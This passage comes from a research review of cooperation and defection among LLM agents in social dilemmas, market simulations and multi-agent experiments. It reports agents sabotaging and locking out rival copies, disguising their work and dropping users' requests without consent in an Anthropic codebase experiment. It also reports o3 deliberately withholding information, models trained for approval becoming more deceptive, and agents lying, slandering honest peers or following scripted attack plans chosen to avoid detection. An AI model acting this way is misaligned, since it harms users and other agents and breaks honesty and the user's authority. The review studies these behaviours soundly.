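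The researchers counted an agent as a free-rider in a round if it contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
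| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The top four models lack the reasoning training that all five entries below them have. Agents in groups where cooperation grew were 63 percentage points more likely to appeal to cooperation in their stated reasons than agents in groups where it collapsed. Agents in the collapsing groups more often cited the game's equilibrium or the benefit of living off others' contributions.

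The o3-mini agents, however, contributed more on average at higher reasoning effort. The high-effort agents seem to have made either generous or selfish moves, while the medium-effort ones mostly contributed about half their tokens. The high-effort figures and those for o1-preview come from a single run each, so both are weak evidence.

The two studies' results also differ for DeepSeek-V3, which never free-rode in the later study but contributed in only 23% of Li and Shirado's one-off games. The later game was repeated, allowed partial contributions and offered rewards, any of which could explain the difference. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that changing only the scale of the payoffs, which leaves the strategic problem the same, changed how often models cooperated, by amounts that depended on the model and the language. A cooperation rate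 from one game is therefore weak evidence about a whole class of models.

### The developer matters more than reasoning

A larger comparison suggests that the early reasoning models were not typical of later ones. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size, its generation or whether it reasoned at length.

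Thinking made almost no difference to cooperation in the models tested both with and without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time in one mode and 39.8% in the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it.

Cooperation fell with each generation of OpenAI's "Mini" models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. It rose with each generation of Google's "Flash" models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3. Both families became more capable over this period, so capability alone cannot explain both trends.

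Comparisons between cheap and leading models are less reliable. The cheaper models played both one another and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while the nine leading models played only the fixed strategies, with one trial of each combination. The leading Claude models cooperated about 30 percentage points more often than Haiku, but part of that gap may come from the difference in opponents.

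Most of the games had a known length of ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Claude did retaliate, cooperating only 4.5% of the time just after a partner had defected. Affonso suggests that Claude values cooperation for its own sake while Gemini cooperates strategically, but notes that Claude may not have reasoned backwards from the last round. This difference is hard to see in the two models' cooperation rates over all ten rounds, 56% and 72%.

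A longer memory of past play can also reduce cooperation, even without reasoning. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B played the prisoner's dilemma with reasoning turned off. It cooperated 99% of the time when given the shortest history of past play and 25% when given the longest. Three other models almost always cooperated, however much history they had.

### When helping costs nothing

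In the games so far, low cooperation may only show that a model identified defecting as the higher-scoring choice. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes that incentive. Ten agents, all copies of one model, each hold some of 100 pieces of information. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces, and a public directory lists who holds what. Agents can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like. Sending is free, and the sender keeps its own copy. The prompt tells every agent to maximize the group's total revenue and to cooperate.

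Under the earlier formula, an agent with any w above zero should send what others ask for. An agent with w = 0 has no reason to send or to refuse, unless it follows its instructions, and only a spiteful agent has a reason to withhold.

A simple program that asks for everything it needs, answers every request and submits its work immediately completes about 204 tasks in twenty rounds. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software made all the requests, agents only had to answer them and submit their work, so a shortfall suggested that they were unwilling to help. When software answered all the requests, a shortfall suggested that the agents lacked the ability.

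| Model | Agents do everything | Software makes requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash helped readily but was poor at asking for what it needed. The three OpenAI reasoning models performed almost perfectly once they no longer had to rely on each other's help. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models withhold information on purpose.

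The o3 agents' private notes support this. About 39% of them contained language about withholding, bargaining or putting oneself first, compared with none of the notes from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the setting did not require bargaining.

The conclusion is doubtful for o3-mini, since only 0.1% of its notes contained such language. When software made the requests, o3-mini also submitted only 61% of the tasks it could finish, down from 95%, and failing to submit its own work doesn't withhold help from others. The model may have been overwhelmed by the number of automatic requests, and automatic answers would have reduced its workload too. Even o3 submitted fewer than half of the tasks it could finish when it had to do everything itself, so some of its poor result was probably due to confusion.

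The researchers then tried three remedies. A short protocol instructing agents to request what they needed, send what others asked for and submit immediately doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised o3's by 83%. A bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. Hiding the agents' relative earnings helped most of the weaker performers, but Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15% fewer tasks, though its results varied widely between runs. The diagnosis did not fully predict which remedy would work best, since GPT-5-mini had seemed to lack willingness but gained more from clearer instructions than from payment.

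The claim that capability does not predict cooperation is based on a correlation of 0.16 between these results and the models' scores on a popular ranking. With eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be strong in either direction. The study shows that a capable model can cooperate poorly, as o3 did, but provides little evidence about the general trend.

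### Three agents and one codebase

The best evidence that newer models can be more cooperative comes from an Anthropic experiment. Researchers gave three copies of a Claude model incompatible instructions to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. They had four hours, and the researchers ran 120 episodes per model.

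Whatever model they ran on, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them deliberately and began to sabotage them. They shut down one another's programs, blocked one another's access to the machine and disguised their own work so that the others would leave it alone.

In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent locked out the others or the fight was never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. Agents that made peace typically realized that the others had conflicting orders, cleaned up the damage, apologized and asked for a human to decide.

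The 98% figure does not show that in some Mythos 5 runs, one agent won by force before restoring the others' access and negotiating. Anthropic warns that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can take forceful action faster. An hour-long lockout may do lasting harm outside a test.

A truce could also leave users worse off. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to compare the speed of the three versions and let the winner keep the program. The agent using the language Rust looked for measures that would appear neutral but favor Rust. The losing agents then gave up their users' requests without the users' consent.

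Mythos 5 also did far better in a test with no conflict. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts that everyone knew favored the wrong option, but each agent held other facts that together pointed to the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, compared with 17–36% for groups of the other models. As in Yadav and colleagues' study, agents had to share information and lost nothing by doing so, and here the most capable model did best. But all of these were Claude models, so the improvement may reflect changes in Anthropic's training as much as greater ability.

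### Four explanations

If reasoning just helps models calculate their own interest, they should defect when they gain from it and cooperate otherwise. That fits Gemini 3 Pro's betrayal in the last round and the near-universal defection in CoopEval's one-off games, where the prompt told models to maximize their own points. It also fits the truces, since an endless fight leaves nobody with a working program. But it doesn't fit o3's refusal to share information for free, because o3 gained nothing by withholding it and was instructed to maximize the group's revenue.

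Models may instead treat any game as a contest to win. Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning techniques push models toward zero-sum thinking because some of these techniques descend from programs built to beat people at poker. The history of a technique is weak evidence about the models that use it today. The talk of bargaining in o3's notes is better evidence, as are the gains when Yadav and colleagues hid the agents' earnings. But they also removed system messages and each agent's record of its earlier thoughts at the same time, so it is unclear whether hiding the earnings caused the gains.

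The way models are trained to reason may also affect cooperation more than whether they reason before answering. Developers teach reasoning largely by rewarding a single model for its own correct answers, which gives it no practice in caring how others do. Byrnes has a similar worry, that reinforcement learning reduces the niceness models get from imitating people. An effect of training would explain why o1 was much less generous than GPT-4o, while switching on Claude's thinking changed little. But the public evidence cannot separate this effect from other differences between developers, including how they train models to behave well.

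Anthropic thinks the truces happened partly because more capable models understand others better. An agent that sees its rival as a colleague with different orders, rather than as an enemy, has a reason to talk instead of escalating. Anthropic also thinks a model needs the judgment to stop following an instruction when the situation has become ambiguous.

Understanding other agents is not always enough for cooperation, and copies of one model can sometimes do better by following a shared rule than by predicting each other. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied similar agents that could not communicate. In one task, two agents had to pick different targets. An agent that predicts its copy's choice and switches to avoid it may still collide with it, because the copy has made the same prediction and switched too. When agents had to split up, they predicted their partner's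 target correctly only about 30% of the time. In GovSim without communication, groups whose agents predicted one another had a total gain of 207, compared with 400 for groups whose agents worked out a division of labor from the shared situation and their assigned roles.

### An experiment to tell them apart

Comparing finished models cannot separate these explanations, because reasoning, training and general ability change together from one model to the next. A better experiment would train several copies of one model with the same amount of reinforcement learning on the same problems, rewarding some copies for their own answers and others for their team's result. Each copy would then face three situations, with both short and long reasoning: a repeated dilemma with a known last round, a free-help task with rankings either visible or hidden, and a conflict over a shared program in which agents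 either know or do not know each other's instructions.

| If the cause is … | the experiment should show that … |
|---|---|
| Better calculation of self-interest | longer reasoning increases defection in the last round but does not reduce free help |
| Treating games as contests | longer reasoning reduces free help when rankings are visible, and much less when they are hidden |
| Rewards for individual scores | copies rewarded for their own answers help less than copies rewarded for team results, however long they reason |
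| Better understanding of others | weaker models make peace almost as often as stronger ones once they know the others' instructions |

More than one of these explanations could be true, and the sizes of the effects would then show where to intervene. Outside researchers can already vary the reasoning, the rankings and what agents know about each other. Varying the rewards requires access to a model's training, so the developers or a group working with an open model would have to do that.

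## Whether competition among agents favours exploiters

A population of agents can become more or less cooperative even if no agent changes, because people choose which agents to run. A company that sees a competitor's purchasing agent getting better prices may switch to the same model or copy the prompt. Agents that earn more then become more common, whether they do it by good work or by cheating.

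This process requires very little of the agents themselves. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran markets of twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that differed only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent tried the same hard arithmetic problem and earned 100 units for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

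In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In another, wrong answers cost nothing but agents paid for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The surviving prompts in that market contained orders such as "Silence is mandatory". The agents received no feedback, did not remember earlier rounds and did not know how the market paid, so they could not have been scheming. When the researchers replaced agents at random instead, accuracy did not fall, so rewording the prompts cannot by itself explain the drop.

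### The arithmetic of copying

Replicator dynamics is a model of this process in which strategies with above-average payoffs become more common. In a simple version, a strategy's share of the next generation is its current share times its payoff, divided by the population's average payoff.

Suppose agents meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If a share x of them cooperate, a cooperator earns 3x on average and a defector earns 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. Defectors therefore earn 1 + x more on average than cooperators, whatever the value of x.

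In a population with 90% cooperators, cooperators earn 2.7, defectors earn 4.6, and the average is 2.89. The cooperators' share falls to 0.9 × 2.7 / 2.89, or 84%, in the next generation and to about 5% after seven. Every user who switched to a defector gained by doing so, but nearly all of them end up worse off because the average payoff has dropped to about 1.16.

The result changes if each pair plays ten rounds and the cooperators copy their partner's last move, starting with cooperation. A constant defector gets 5 points against a copier in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. The table shows an agent's own total.

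| | Partner copies | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy** | 30 | 9 |
| **Always defect** | 14 | 10 |

If a share p of the population are copiers, a copier averages 30p + 9(1 − p), or 9 + 21p. A defector averages 14p + 10(1 − p), or 10 + 4p. Copiers earn more when 17p is greater than 1, so they take over once they exceed 1/17 of the population, or about 6%. Below that share, defectors take over. With n rounds the threshold is 1/(2n − 3), which is about 33% for three rounds and about 0.5% for a hundred.

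This calculation includes only two strategies, and adding others could change the result. An agent that copies for nine rounds and defects in the tenth gets 32 points from a copier, so users who know the length of the game would switch to it. Defectors could also exploit agents that always cooperate, getting 50 points from each one they meet. These agents can become common by chance because they do as well as copiers when there are no defectors.

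### When models write the strategies

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) told ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral and to write complete plans for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. ChatGPT-4o then turned the plans into programs. Each population had twelve agents, and every agent played 1,000 rounds against every other, using a random plan of its own type each time. The simulation then replaced a random agent with a copy of another, with high scorers more likely to be copied, and repeated this until all twelve were of one type.

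*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models. The table shows how often the aggressive type took over when the models received the basic prompt. The last column gives the results when each move had a 10% chance of being switched to its opposite.

| Model | 4 of 12 aggressive at the start | 8 of 12 aggressive | 8 of 12 aggressive, with errors |
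|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if type made no difference | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 36% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 22% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 36% | 63% |

Aggression did no better than chance in any of these conditions and usually did much worse, though the results varied by model. The scores in individual matches explain the gap between the two older models. In a population with eight aggressive ChatGPT-4o agents, the average scores across an agent's eleven matches add up to 21.4 whether it is aggressive or cooperative, so neither type has an advantage, which fits the 66% in the table. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the totals are 16.6 for an aggressive agent and 20.2 for a cooperative one.

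Whether aggression spreads also depends on how users choose which agents to copy. Aggressive ChatGPT-4o agents earned 2.09 points a round against cooperative ones, which earned 1.55, but two cooperative agents playing each other earned 3 each. Selection by total earnings therefore worked against aggression, though aggression would have spread if users had copied whichever agent beat its partner.

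Errors helped aggressive agents in most cases. Willis and colleagues suggest this is because a partner cannot tell a deliberate defection from an accidental one. Asking a model to criticize and improve its own plan also helped aggressive agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised the rate of aggressive takeovers from 12% to 59% when eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive. But the improved aggressive plans earned 2.43 points a round against each other, compared with 1.00 for the originals, so the agents that took over were no longer very aggressive.

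### Hundreds of agents in larger groups

Cooperation did much worse when *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) moved from pairs to groups. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini were told to be either selfish or collective-minded and wrote plans for three games. The first was a public goods game in which contributions were doubled. In the second, everyone benefited if at least half the group contributed. In the third, players harvested a shared resource that could run out. Players saw how many others had cooperated in the last round but not which ones.

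The simulation had 512 users, each running one agent. After every four games, each user compared results with another user chosen at random. The more the other user had earned, the more likely the first was to adopt their model and instruction. The table shows the outcome after 2,000 generations. Welfare runs from 0%, the worst possible total for the group, to 100%, the best.

| Game | Collective-minded, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective-minded, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
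|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Contribution threshold | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, a player who contributes one unit gets back half a unit in a group of 4 but only 1/32 of a unit in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of collective-minded agents. If half of all users run such agents, one in 16 groups of 4 will have no other kind, but almost no groups of 64 will. Groups made up entirely of these agents do very well, which gives other users a reason to copy them. Willis and colleagues think this is probably why cooperation partly survived in the small groups.

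Selfish GPT-5.4 Mini agents did best in the large groups, making up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the threshold game. Yet in Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment, GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models. Its aggressive plans there involved almost no cooperation, and they failed in pairs because the partner stopped cooperating too. But in an anonymous group of 64, nobody can retaliate against one free-rider without hurting everyone else.

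All three models in the large-group results were recent, so those results don't show that newer models are worse than older ones. Zúñiga Bolívar's comparison of generations suggests little change, at least in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced almost the same outcomes as Claude 3.5 Sonnet when there were no errors and the starting numbers were equal.

### Selection under cooperation mechanisms

The players in these large groups had no way to make agreements. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues applied replicator dynamics to games with mechanisms that make cooperation advantageous, such as contracts and mediators. They started with equal shares of six models and ran 1,000 steps. A score of 0 again means everyone defects, and 1 means everyone cooperates.

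| Mechanism | Equal shares of each model | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracting | 0.801 | 0.999 |

GPT-4o did poorly without a mechanism because it often cooperated, and also did poorly with a mediator because it often failed to delegate. It would have scored only 0.251 against the population that selection produced under mediation.

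Selection also removed some of the gains models made at others' expense. Under contracts, the score of Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning fell from 1.138 to 0.999 once its weaker partners became rare. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B fell from second place to second to last. A model that does well in a mixed market may therefore depend on weaker partners that selection later removes.

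These results are the best evidence that competition can favor cooperation, but selection was only among six general-purpose models. None had been trained to exploit a contract or a mediator, and no new strategies could enter later. The results also don't cover reputation, because partners changed every round and the researchers could not calculate how each model would fare against a changing population.

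### Selection by training

Developers can also select within a single model, by training it on the outputs that succeeded. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Each model wrote two versions of each item, and twenty simulated readers, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions and, in one variant, on the readers' comments too.

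The table gives that variant's results. The win rate is how often readers preferred the trained model's message to the untrained one's, so 50% means no gain. Another model, GPT-4o, judged which messages misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| Setting | Model | Win rate | Deceptive before training | Deceptive after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
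| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Votes | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Votes | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Engagement | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Engagement | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't specify the material. Qwen's social media posts had the largest increase in deception and also the largest gain. The exception was Llama's posts, which became both more popular and more accurate.

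The increases are smaller than El and Zou's summary suggests. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14% is Llama's increase from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. When El and Zou described the simulated readers by age, income and similar traits instead of by life story, election disinformation did not rise on average, though misrepresentation in sales still did. There is good evidence that training for approval can make a model more deceptive, but only weak evidence of how much.

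Agents that revise their own strategies may drift the same way. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid against each other for work and reflected on the results between rounds. They moved towards deceptive bids, partly because deception carried over to new tasks better than honest strategies did. Deception could let an agent that had won nothing start winning contracts without getting any better at the work.

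### What the models leave out

None of these simulations included courts. El and Zou based their test for misleading sales pitches on American law against deceptive sales practices, but sellers that failed it faced no penalty. AI companies can also refuse to train models for some uses. OpenAI rejected El and Zou's request to train GPT-4o-mini through its service because the job involved election content, though they found no similar restriction on sales or social media.

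Real customers can also find out that they were cheated. El and Zou had people compare 925 pairs of pitches, and they preferred the trained Llama's pitch 56% of the time, but nobody then had to use the product. A customer who received a case made of a different material than the pitch claimed might return it and leave a bad review. Such consequences can matter a lot. In Pilgrim and colleagues' two markets, accuracy collapsed where buyers paid for any answer and rose to 94% where wrong answers were expensive.

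Buyers who value honesty can help even if they never meet the same seller twice, as long as they can recognize honest ones. Suppose agents play the prisoner's dilemma once, but a fraction r of meetings bring together two agents of the same type, and the rest are random. In same-type meetings, cooperators earn 3 and defectors 1, a lead of 2 for cooperators. In random meetings, defectors lead by 1 + x, as before. Cooperators therefore earn more overall when

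2r > (1 − r)(1 + x)

If r is above one half, this holds no matter how common cooperators are. A trusted brand or a reputation from outside the game could raise r.

Willis and colleagues also left out brand loyalty and switching costs, which could keep users with a dishonest agent as easily as with an honest one. Buyers may also stop judging sellers for themselves. El and Zou expect AI assistants to do more of people's shopping, in which case simulated customers would closely resemble real ones. A seller could then train its agent against the same model its customers use, and the customers' protection would depend on how well that model spots false claims.

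## How much damage one uncooperative agent can do

Competition may take many generations to remove an exploiter, and a shared resource may not last that long. The harm one agent does in the meantime depends on how fast the damage grows, whether the others can undo it, and how soon they work out who is responsible.

### One greedy agent in the fishery

This formula gives the stock in GovSim's lake from one month to the next:

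next month's stock = min(100, 2 × (stock − total catch))

Five agents can each take 10 tons of fish a month indefinitely from a full lake of 100 tons. Suppose one of them takes 30 tons instead. The group then takes 70 tons in the first month, and the remaining 30 grow only to 60. If all five try to take the same amounts the next month, they need 70 tons, and the fishery collapses.

The others can instead cut their own catches from the second month on. The table shows the stock at the start of each month if they do.

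| Catch of each other agent | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | 60 | – | – | Collapse in month 2 |
| 5 tons | 60 | 20 | – | Collapse in month 3 |
| 1 ton | 60 | 52 | 36 | Collapse in month 4 |
| Nothing | 60 | 60 | 60 | The lake lasts |

The lake survives only if the other four agents stop fishing altogether. While the greedy agent takes 30 tons a month, a stock of S tons can hold steady only if 2 × (S − 30) is at least S, so S must be at least 60. The first month brings the stock down to exactly 60 tons. If the greedy agent had taken 31 tons a month, nothing the others did from the second month on could have saved the lake.

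A selfish agent also has good reason to overfish when it expects the others to make sacrifices for the lake. If the others keep fishing as before and the agents divide the last 60 tons in proportion to what each wanted, the selfish agent ends with about 56 tons, less than half of the 120 it would have had by taking its fair share all year. If the others stop fishing, it gets 360 tons and each of them gets 10.

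If the four had known from the start what the fifth would take, they could have kept the lake full by catching 5 tons each every month, and each would have finished the year with 60 tons instead of 10. Real agents don't always save the lake when they can. The antisocial agent in *Social Priors* took less than 30 tons on average in the first month, which left the others a chance, but none of its groups lasted the year.

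### Scripted defectors

Kulshreshtha and colleagues measured the damage more systematically by placing one uncooperative agent in each GovSim group of four and giving it one of six behaviours. Three of these, greedy exploitation, panic buying and punishment, were mentioned earlier. The others were strategic deception (making promises it did not intend to keep), threats, and first-mover advantage, in which an agent takes so much at the start that the rest have to accept what is left.

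The table gives the share of runs that lasted all twelve rounds and the average number of rounds survived. The figures for groups with a defector are averages over all six behaviours.

| Model | Lasted 12 rounds, all cooperative | Lasted 12 rounds, one defector | Rounds, all cooperative | Rounds, one defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 20% | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 0% | 12.0 | 5.2 |
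| Llama-3.1-405B | 80% | 0% | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Mistral Large | 33% | 20% | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20% | 0% | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Kulshreshtha and colleagues summarize this as perfect stability among cooperative agents and collapse within one to seven rounds once any of the six behaviours appears. Only the two GPT models were stable when all agents cooperated. Mistral-7B groups failed in the first round with or without a defector, so they provide no evidence of a defector's effect. The claim about collapse is too strong for GPT-5-mini, whose groups sometimes lasted the full twelve rounds with a defector.

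The defector also had a lot of help from a planner, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before each run, the planner wrote five plans covering every round, discarded those that broke the rules, and scored the rest on how much they would gain, how persuasive they were, how hard they would be to detect and how well they fit the intended behaviour. After each round, it revised the rest of the winning plan to fit what the other agents had said and done. A single plan without checking, scoring or revision cut a combined score for the health of the fishery to about 51% of its normal level, while the full procedure cut it to about 16%. The greedy agent also had instructions to use up the resource as quickly as possible, which an indifferent agent with any foresight would avoid. The results are best read as the damage that a determined attacker with a good planner can do, and a model that is merely selfish may do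 less.

Greedy exploitation and first-mover advantage destroyed the fishery fastest. Deception took longer, probably because a liar has to look cooperative for a while. The threatening agent announced that it would take 25 tons a month and would empty the lake if anyone objected. If the other three had given in and taken about 8 tons each, the total would have been a sustainable 50 tons. But no GPT-4.1-mini group with a defector of any kind lasted the year, so either the others did not cut their catch enough or the agent carried out its threat.

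Counting punishment as uncooperative is debatable, since the threat of punishment is what makes selfish agents cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Groups with a punisher lasted longest, because the punisher behaved well until somebody broke its rule. In a sample plan, however, the rule was badly designed, which is a good reason to object to that punisher but not to punishment in general. The agent warned that it would take 40 tons every month, forever, once anyone took more than 8. In the all-cooperative runs, GPT-4.1-mini agents averaged 10 tons a month, which was sustainable but would have broken the rule. If three agents took 10 tons each and the punisher took 40, the total would be 70, which empties the lake in two months in the calculation above. The punishment would also harm everybody, not only whoever broke the rule.

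### When others can undo the damage

Shared resources such as fisheries are close to a worst case, because other agents cannot put back what one agent takes. Wrong answers are easier to repair, since an honest agent can check a sum for itself and need not be misled by a neighbor's bad answer. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) tested networks of seven language-model agents on school mathematics problems and found that most kept their consensus even with six malicious members, while conventional software agents failed with more than two or three. This reliability required many rounds of messages between neighbors.

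The damage also depends on how the group divides its work. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes an experiment with faulty agents in which performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchy and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures. Letting agents challenge each other's output, or adding a reviewer, recovered up to 96.4% of the errors. A reviewer would help much less in the fishery unless it could stop a catch before it happened.

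### Gossip as a defence

Agents that cannot undo the harm may still be able to warn each other. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a system of public gossip called ALIGN. In the main game, one agent can give up 1 point so that another gains 5. In their next round, each takes the opposite role with a new partner. Nine agents play 36 rounds, and no pair meets twice, so no agent can directly return a favor or retaliate. After each round, the recipient posts a public message about the donor, ranging in tone from praise to harsh criticism.

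If the recipients report honestly and future donors refuse to give to anyone with a reported defection, an agent that keeps giving pays 1 now, receives 5 next round, pays 1 in the round after that, and so on. With later payoffs discounted by δ, this is worth

−1 + 5δ − δ² + 5δ³ − … = (5δ − 1) / (1 − δ²)

An agent that refuses gets nothing from then on, so giving is worthwhile if δ is at least 1/5. The prompts set δ at 0.99 and told the agents to care only about their own payoffs, so the groups contained no trained cooperators like the seed agents described earlier. The four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models never gave anything without gossip, but gave in 69–100% of rounds with it.

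Zhu and colleagues then added an agent that never gave or posted. The other agents gave it less and less as reports of its conduct spread. In a harder test, two attackers never gave, falsely praised each other and accused honest agents of defecting. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the public reports with their own experience and discounted accusations that did not match it.

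That comparison is a limited measure of the damage, because honest agents can earn more than two slanderers and still earn much less than they would have without them. A defector in this game is also fairly harmless, since it can withhold a gift but cannot take anything. Each agent donates and receives only four times, so gossip has to prevent only a few bad gifts. In the fishery, the first report would arrive after the first month, when the lake was already down to 60 tons.

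Gossip also failed in some conditions. When agents knew which round would be the last, reasoning models almost stopped giving despite the gossip, as theory predicts. Some models also gave less when donors reported their own conduct. DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning still gave every time and always told the truth, but Qwen3-235B's giving rate fell from 69% to zero, and it described its own actions honestly in only 36% of rounds. Llama 4 Maverick's giving rate fell from 94% to 15%. Three of the eight models gave in fewer than a quarter of rounds, though Zhu and colleagues accurately describe the system as robust to self-reports for most models.

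False reports harm honest agents even when nobody is attacking. In one exchange, Qwen3-235B received 5 points from a donor, then accused that donor of defecting and advised everyone to withhold help from it. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for a gift the donor never made.

The wording of the messages seems to matter less than whether the agents share an understanding of what they mean. When recipients could post only a 0 or a 1, with no defined meaning, OpenAI's o4-mini gave 20% of the time. When the prompt defined 1 as approval and 0 as a warning, it gave 99% of the time, about the same as with full gossip. This supports the earlier suggestion that reputation did poorly in CoopEval partly because of how the agents had to interpret the records. Weaker models did need the words. With the defined signals, Qwen3-235B gave 36% of the time, about half its rate with gossip.

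*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from a game in which agents compete for industrial and military power while drawing on a shared environment. The agents lied about their planned attacks even without permission to lie. They depleted the environment less when they knew its state and remembered how closely their neighbors had kept to past declarations.

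### Telling which source lies

Gossip and teamwork both depend on knowing whom to believe. Anthropic tested whether its models notice a liar without being warned about one. In the test, an agent makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it cannot see. It relies on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lies at a fixed rate. The scouts cover overlapping parts of the world, so the liar eventually contradicts the honest ones.

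The models' accuracy diverged as the scout lied more often. Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to as low as 62%. Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules, believing every scout and ignoring a scout once two others contradict it. Newer models came closer to the second rule. They can evidently detect a liar without a warning, at least when it lies about things other sources can see.

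More suspicion would not always help. In the hidden-information test described earlier, the right choice depended on facts that only individual members knew. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly, but groups of every model except Mythos 5 usually chose wrongly. A lone dissenter in that test may be the one worth listening to, so a group that learned to ignore dissenters would do worse on it, even if it did better against an uncooperative agent.

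The lying scout contradicts others about something they have also seen, whereas a group member with a hidden fact reports something nobody else could have seen. It therefore makes sense for an agent to distrust the first and hear out the second. But a clever liar would then lie only about things nobody else can check, and its reports would look just like an honest agent's private information.

In that case the right amount of trust depends on how common such lies are and what they cost. If a fraction q of uncheckable claims are false, acting on a true one gains G and acting on a false one loses L, then believing them pays on average only if

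q < G / (G + L)

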